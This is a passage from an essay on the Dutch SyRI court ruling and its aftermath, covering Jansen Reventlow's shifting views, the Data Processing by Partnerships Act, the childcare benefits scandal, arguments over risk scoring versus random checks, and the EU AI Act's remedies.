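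Scholars have been less critical of the court's reasoning on the second gap in the law. Appelman and colleagues call the focus on missing safeguards "entirely justified", because no independent body had assessed whether a project warranted linking so much data. They value such a review because it can address whether the government should use a system at all, not only how the technology works. The judges relied on all the shortcomings together (6.86), so lawmakers cannot tell from the ruling whether a new law with independent review would be lawful if the risk model stayed secret.

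## The lessons Jansen Reventlow drew and how they have held up

In February 2020 Jansen Reventlow called the SyRI ruling a landmark. By May 2021 she was citing the case mainly as a warning. The ruling still stood, but in the meantime the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and the lower house of parliament had approved a new law on sharing personal data.

### From landmark to warning

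In her lecture shortly before the ruling, Jansen Reventlow distinguished two aims for lawsuits over algorithms. One is to regulate an algorithm's use, by having the court make it fair, accountable and transparent. The other is to draw what she called red lines, by asking whether anyone should use algorithms for a certain purpose at all.

She wondered why litigators discussed red lines so little. One of the few proposals she had found was the German Data Ethics Commission's suggestion of a full or partial ban on applications with "an untenable potential for harm". She hoped that cases about regulation would settle practical questions, such as what a human rights impact assessment should contain, but said there were no good examples yet. The transcript does not mention SyRI, although the hearing had taken place three months earlier.

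Eight days after the ruling, Jansen Reventlow (2020), in *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, called it a landmark and an important step towards protecting some of the most vulnerable groups in society.

Her tone was different in March 2021, when she wrote about the childcare benefits scandal for Politico. In a passage on the Berkman Klein Center's *Automated racism* page, she criticises the Dutch government for failing to reckon with institutional racism and for proposing to expand automated processes that might discriminate. She does not name SyRI itself there, but she was almost certainly referring to the bill that critics called Super SyRI.

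In her May article *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Marginalised Groups*, Jansen Reventlow (2021) described SyRI as an example of "pre-crime detection", used mostly in neighbourhoods with low incomes and high immigration. She noted that the ruling had not stopped the government from proposing an even more invasive system. Her August article for openDemocracy, *Government algorithms are out of control and ruin lives*, discussed SyRI's planned successor alongside the benefits scandal and argued that the people such systems harm must be able to seek redress directly.

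### Existing rights and new technology

Jansen Reventlow had argued in the lecture that lawyers do not always need new legislation to challenge new technology. Lawmakers often write laws without naming a particular technology, so judges can apply them to later inventions. Her example was Carpenter, in which the US Supreme Court applied the constitution's old protection against unreasonable searches to mobile phone location records. Police now need a warrant to obtain them.

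The SyRI ruling supports her argument, because the judges set aside a modern data-linking law using a treaty from 1950 and needed no special statute on algorithms. But they made little use of the laws she had recommended. She had suggested the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but the judges left that issue open. She had also suggested anti-discrimination law, which the coalition did not invoke separately. The judges did rely on another principle she had recommended, the GDPR's limits on the amount of data, when they interpreted Article 8.

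Another case from the lecture, Malone v. the United Kingdom, is a better guide to what the SyRI ruling achieved. The European Court of Human Rights held that phone tapping without a clear basis in law violated the right to privacy. The United Kingdom responded with a law that required a warrant, so the authorities could go on tapping phones under stricter rules. The Hague District Court also left parliament free to pass a better law. In Jansen Reventlow's terms, the SyRI case was therefore about regulation and did not draw a red line, even though it ended the system.

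One victory in a district court is also weak evidence of how often such cases succeed. In Gothenburg, existing law did little to help a claimant who had to prove what the algorithm did but could not obtain it.

### Super SyRI

Jansen Reventlow already knew before the SyRI ruling that a legislature can undo a court victory. In the lecture she praised American lawyers who had worked against the death penalty step by step, starting with the execution of juveniles and people with disabilities. They eventually won a challenge to the penalty itself, but legislation reversed the result, which she called "unfortunately not an uncommon phenomenon".

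According to D66's *Algorithms and Local Government* (2021), the state secretary for social affairs announced the end of SyRI in April 2020, and the justice ministry proposed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act that same month, within three months of the SyRI ruling. The lower house passed the act on 17 December 2020, according to a debate record of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate.

The Senate took another three and a half years. It asked the data protection authority, the Council of State and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for their views, and the government changed the bill. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* reports that the Council of State considered that these changes largely met its requirements. The Senate approved the bill on 18 June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025.

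Unlike the SyRI legislation, the new law had many opponents. They included the union FNV and the National Client Participation Council, according to the technology news site Computable. Both had taken part in the SyRI case. In the lower house, the MP Jesse Six Dijkstra warned of a very real risk that the government would repeat the mistakes of the benefits scandal, according to the Tweede Kamer record. The SyRI case probably helped to prepare the opposition, but by then the benefits scandal was the stronger argument.

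The nickname Super SyRI is only partly accurate. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law covers four partnerships that already existed:

| Partnership | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Care and Safety Houses | Complex problems that involve crime, care and local government, such as domestic violence |
| Regional Information and Expertise Centres | Fighting organised crime |
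| Financial Expertise Centre | Protecting the integrity of the financial sector and reducing illicit money flows |
| Criminal and Unaccountable Assets Infobox | Tracing hidden assets that may come from crime or tax evasion |

None of them has benefit fraud as its stated purpose, so the law does not simply bring SyRI back. But the method is similar, because organisations again pool personal data that they collected for different reasons. Jansen Reventlow was right that the new law goes further in one respect, since it allows exchanges with private companies such as banks, while only public bodies could take part in SyRI. But a court might accept a greater intrusion to fight organised crime than to find undeclared savings.

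The new law also has safeguards that SyRI lacked. The Government of the Netherlands' *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists a committee to advise on legality and the risk of discrimination, independent privacy audits, checks on data quality and a contact point for the public. People also receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data, although there are exceptions. Computable reported after the vote that the minister had to reassure senators that these exceptions would not become the norm.

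It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the judges who decided the SyRI case. The new committee may be more independent than SyRI's steering group was, but like that group, it only advises. An amendment in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2024), allows the government to add partnerships by decree only when it cannot wait for a statute, and the government must then send parliament a bill as soon as possible.

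The minister had promised to check after a year whether the partnerships were meeting the main safeguards. On 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament the resulting study by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, according to 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026). The law remains in force.

While the bill was still before the Senate, OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* argued that the victory over SyRI was hollow because the politics behind the system had not changed. It did welcome the government's promise of a mandatory register of algorithms. But in *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission that advises the government on discrimination, found that the register was incomplete and relied on agencies to register their systems voluntarily.

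### Whether better data would help

In the May 2021 article, Jansen Reventlow objected to treating discrimination by algorithms mainly as a problem of biased or inaccurate data. She argued that some uses deepen exclusion and inequality in themselves, so governments must restrict them rather than try to improve them. As she put it in August, "Even a perfectly working tool of oppression is still a tool of oppression."

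The childcare benefits scandal is the most serious Dutch example. Working parents could claim up to 90% of their daycare costs from the state, but had to repay the money if the tax authorities decided they had received it wrongly. The authorities used an algorithm to choose which claims to examine, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* reports that nationality was one of the algorithm's risk factors. The tax authorities ran this system themselves, separately from SyRI, and the SyRI ruling did not deal with it, although Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, describes it as an application of SyRI.

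In August 2021, Jansen Reventlow cited an estimate that the authorities had wrongly accused 46,000 parents of fraud. Blokker puts the number of parents involved in the scandal at more than 35,000. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Jansen Reventlow's Politico article, part of which reappeared as *Automated racism* (2022), also reported that the tax authority had wrongly put 180,000 people on secret blacklists.

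Removing nationality from the algorithm would have ended one form of discrimination, but the repayment rule would still have ruined families, even if an unbiased algorithm had selected different ones. Blokker explains that when the authorities suspected fraud, they reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even if the irregularity concerned only part of it. For example, a parent who received EUR 12,000 and could not account for EUR 500 would have had to repay the full EUR 12,000.

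This supports Jansen Reventlow's view that the setting matters as much as the technology. But it does not show that the government should ban risk scoring, because the government could have changed the repayment rule instead. A ban also would not have protected everyone. In The Correspondent's *Can you expect algorithms to be unbiased?*, one participant points to a group of parents who lost their allowance because of an overzealous team of investigators. He calls this "just human bias".

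Other Dutch authorities had similar trouble. DUO, the student finance agency, checked whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really lived away from home. It was more likely to check students with a migration background, and in 2024 it apologised for indirect discrimination. *The Suspicious System*, by The Institute for Technology in the Public Interest, describes how Rotterdam, whose mayor had stopped SyRI in 2019, used machine learning from the consultancy Accenture to predict fraud.

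Better data can correct some of these errors. If 2% of benefit recipients break the rules in each of two neighbourhoods, inspectors who check 400 people in one and 100 in the other can expect to find 8 cases and 2 cases. A model trained on the number of cases will treat the first neighbourhood as four times as risky, only because inspectors checked more people there. If they checked a random sample in both places, the difference would disappear.

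The Staatscommissie finds that several agencies use profiles at the same time, often against the same groups, a harm that better data is less likely to fix. A family might face checks by the benefits office, the tax authority and the municipality in one year. Even if each agency had an accurate model and a good reason for its own check, nobody would have decided that the family should undergo all three.

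The case for regulated risk scoring starts from the fact that inspectors cannot check everyone. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recipients break the rules and an agency can make 500 checks. Random checks would find about 10 of the 200. If one in ten of the people a model selects has broken the rules, the agency would find 50 and check 450 honest people instead of 490. The Hague District Court accepted the basic idea when it held that risk profiling does not in itself violate Article 8. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, likewise presents SyRI as a failure of implementation.

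However, this argument depends on the model being accurate, and Dutch agencies have seldom proved that. No SyRI project found a new case of fraud. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, says research shows that random sampling is at least as effective. That cannot be true of every model, because one that predicts better than chance will find more cases per check. But an agency could easily test its model by checking a random sample alongside the people the model selects. If it finds fraud equally often in both groups, the model isn't helping it find fraud.

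In May 2026 the commission made a non-binding recommendation that the government stop its current data-driven profiling and instead use random checks or check everyone. That is close to the restriction Jansen Reventlow wanted five years earlier, but it is not an absolute red line. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to show that its profiles do not discriminate directly or indirectly, and to keep monitoring them.

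### Redress and the EU AI Act

The SyRI case did not compensate individuals and was not meant to. The parents in the benefits scandal were entitled to compensation, but Jansen Reventlow reported in August 2021 that handling all their claims could take up to ten years. She wanted people to be able to take action themselves when technology violated their rights, and criticised the European Commission's draft AI Act for not providing for this.

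The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives people some remedies. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the act complain to the authority that supervises the market. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. Neither article entitles them to compensation, which they still have to seek under other laws.

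The act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban risk scoring in welfare as such. Systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits, count as high-risk and must meet extra requirements.

Public bodies will have to assess how high-risk systems may affect fundamental rights before using them, but only from December 2027, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026), a news article for Dutch municipalities. They will have to examine risks to privacy, equal treatment and access to essential services, record how they will limit those risks, and report to the regulator. This resembles the separate assessment of each project that the State never made for SyRI. The Dutch data protection authority has advised organisations to start practising now.

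The act might have done little to help someone whom SyRI flagged. The right to an explanation is of little use to a person who does not know about the risk report. SyRI might not have counted as AI either, since the act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the State described SyRI as a simple decision tree. The act therefore only partly meets Jansen Reventlow's demand for direct redress, and it does least for people whom an agency investigates in secret.

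### The turn to community-led cases

Since founding Systemic Justice in June 2021, Jansen Reventlow has put more emphasis on who controls a lawsuit. The Asser Institute's *[New podcast] Strategic litigation* (2025) summarises an interview in which she argues for "community-driven litigation". Lawyers usually choose the strategy and then look for suitable claimants. She wants the affected community to be in charge of the case, with lawyers supporting it, because she believes the people who suffer an injustice know the solutions.

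The institute's summary does not mention SyRI. The notes on Nani Jansen Reventlow's website, where she lists interviews about her 2024 book *Radicale rechtvaardigheid* and its English edition, *Radical Justice*, do not mention it either. The closest connection is in the openDemocracy article, published two months after she founded Systemic Justice. It discusses SyRI's successor and calls for direct redress, but she does not say there that the SyRI case changed her approach.

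Residents of the targeted neighbourhoods had no part in planning the case, so it would have been a reasonable argument for the change. But it also shows why her method is difficult to apply to secret systems. A community can lead a case only if its members know what the government is doing to them, while the coalition could challenge the SyRI legislation without finding anyone who had been flagged.
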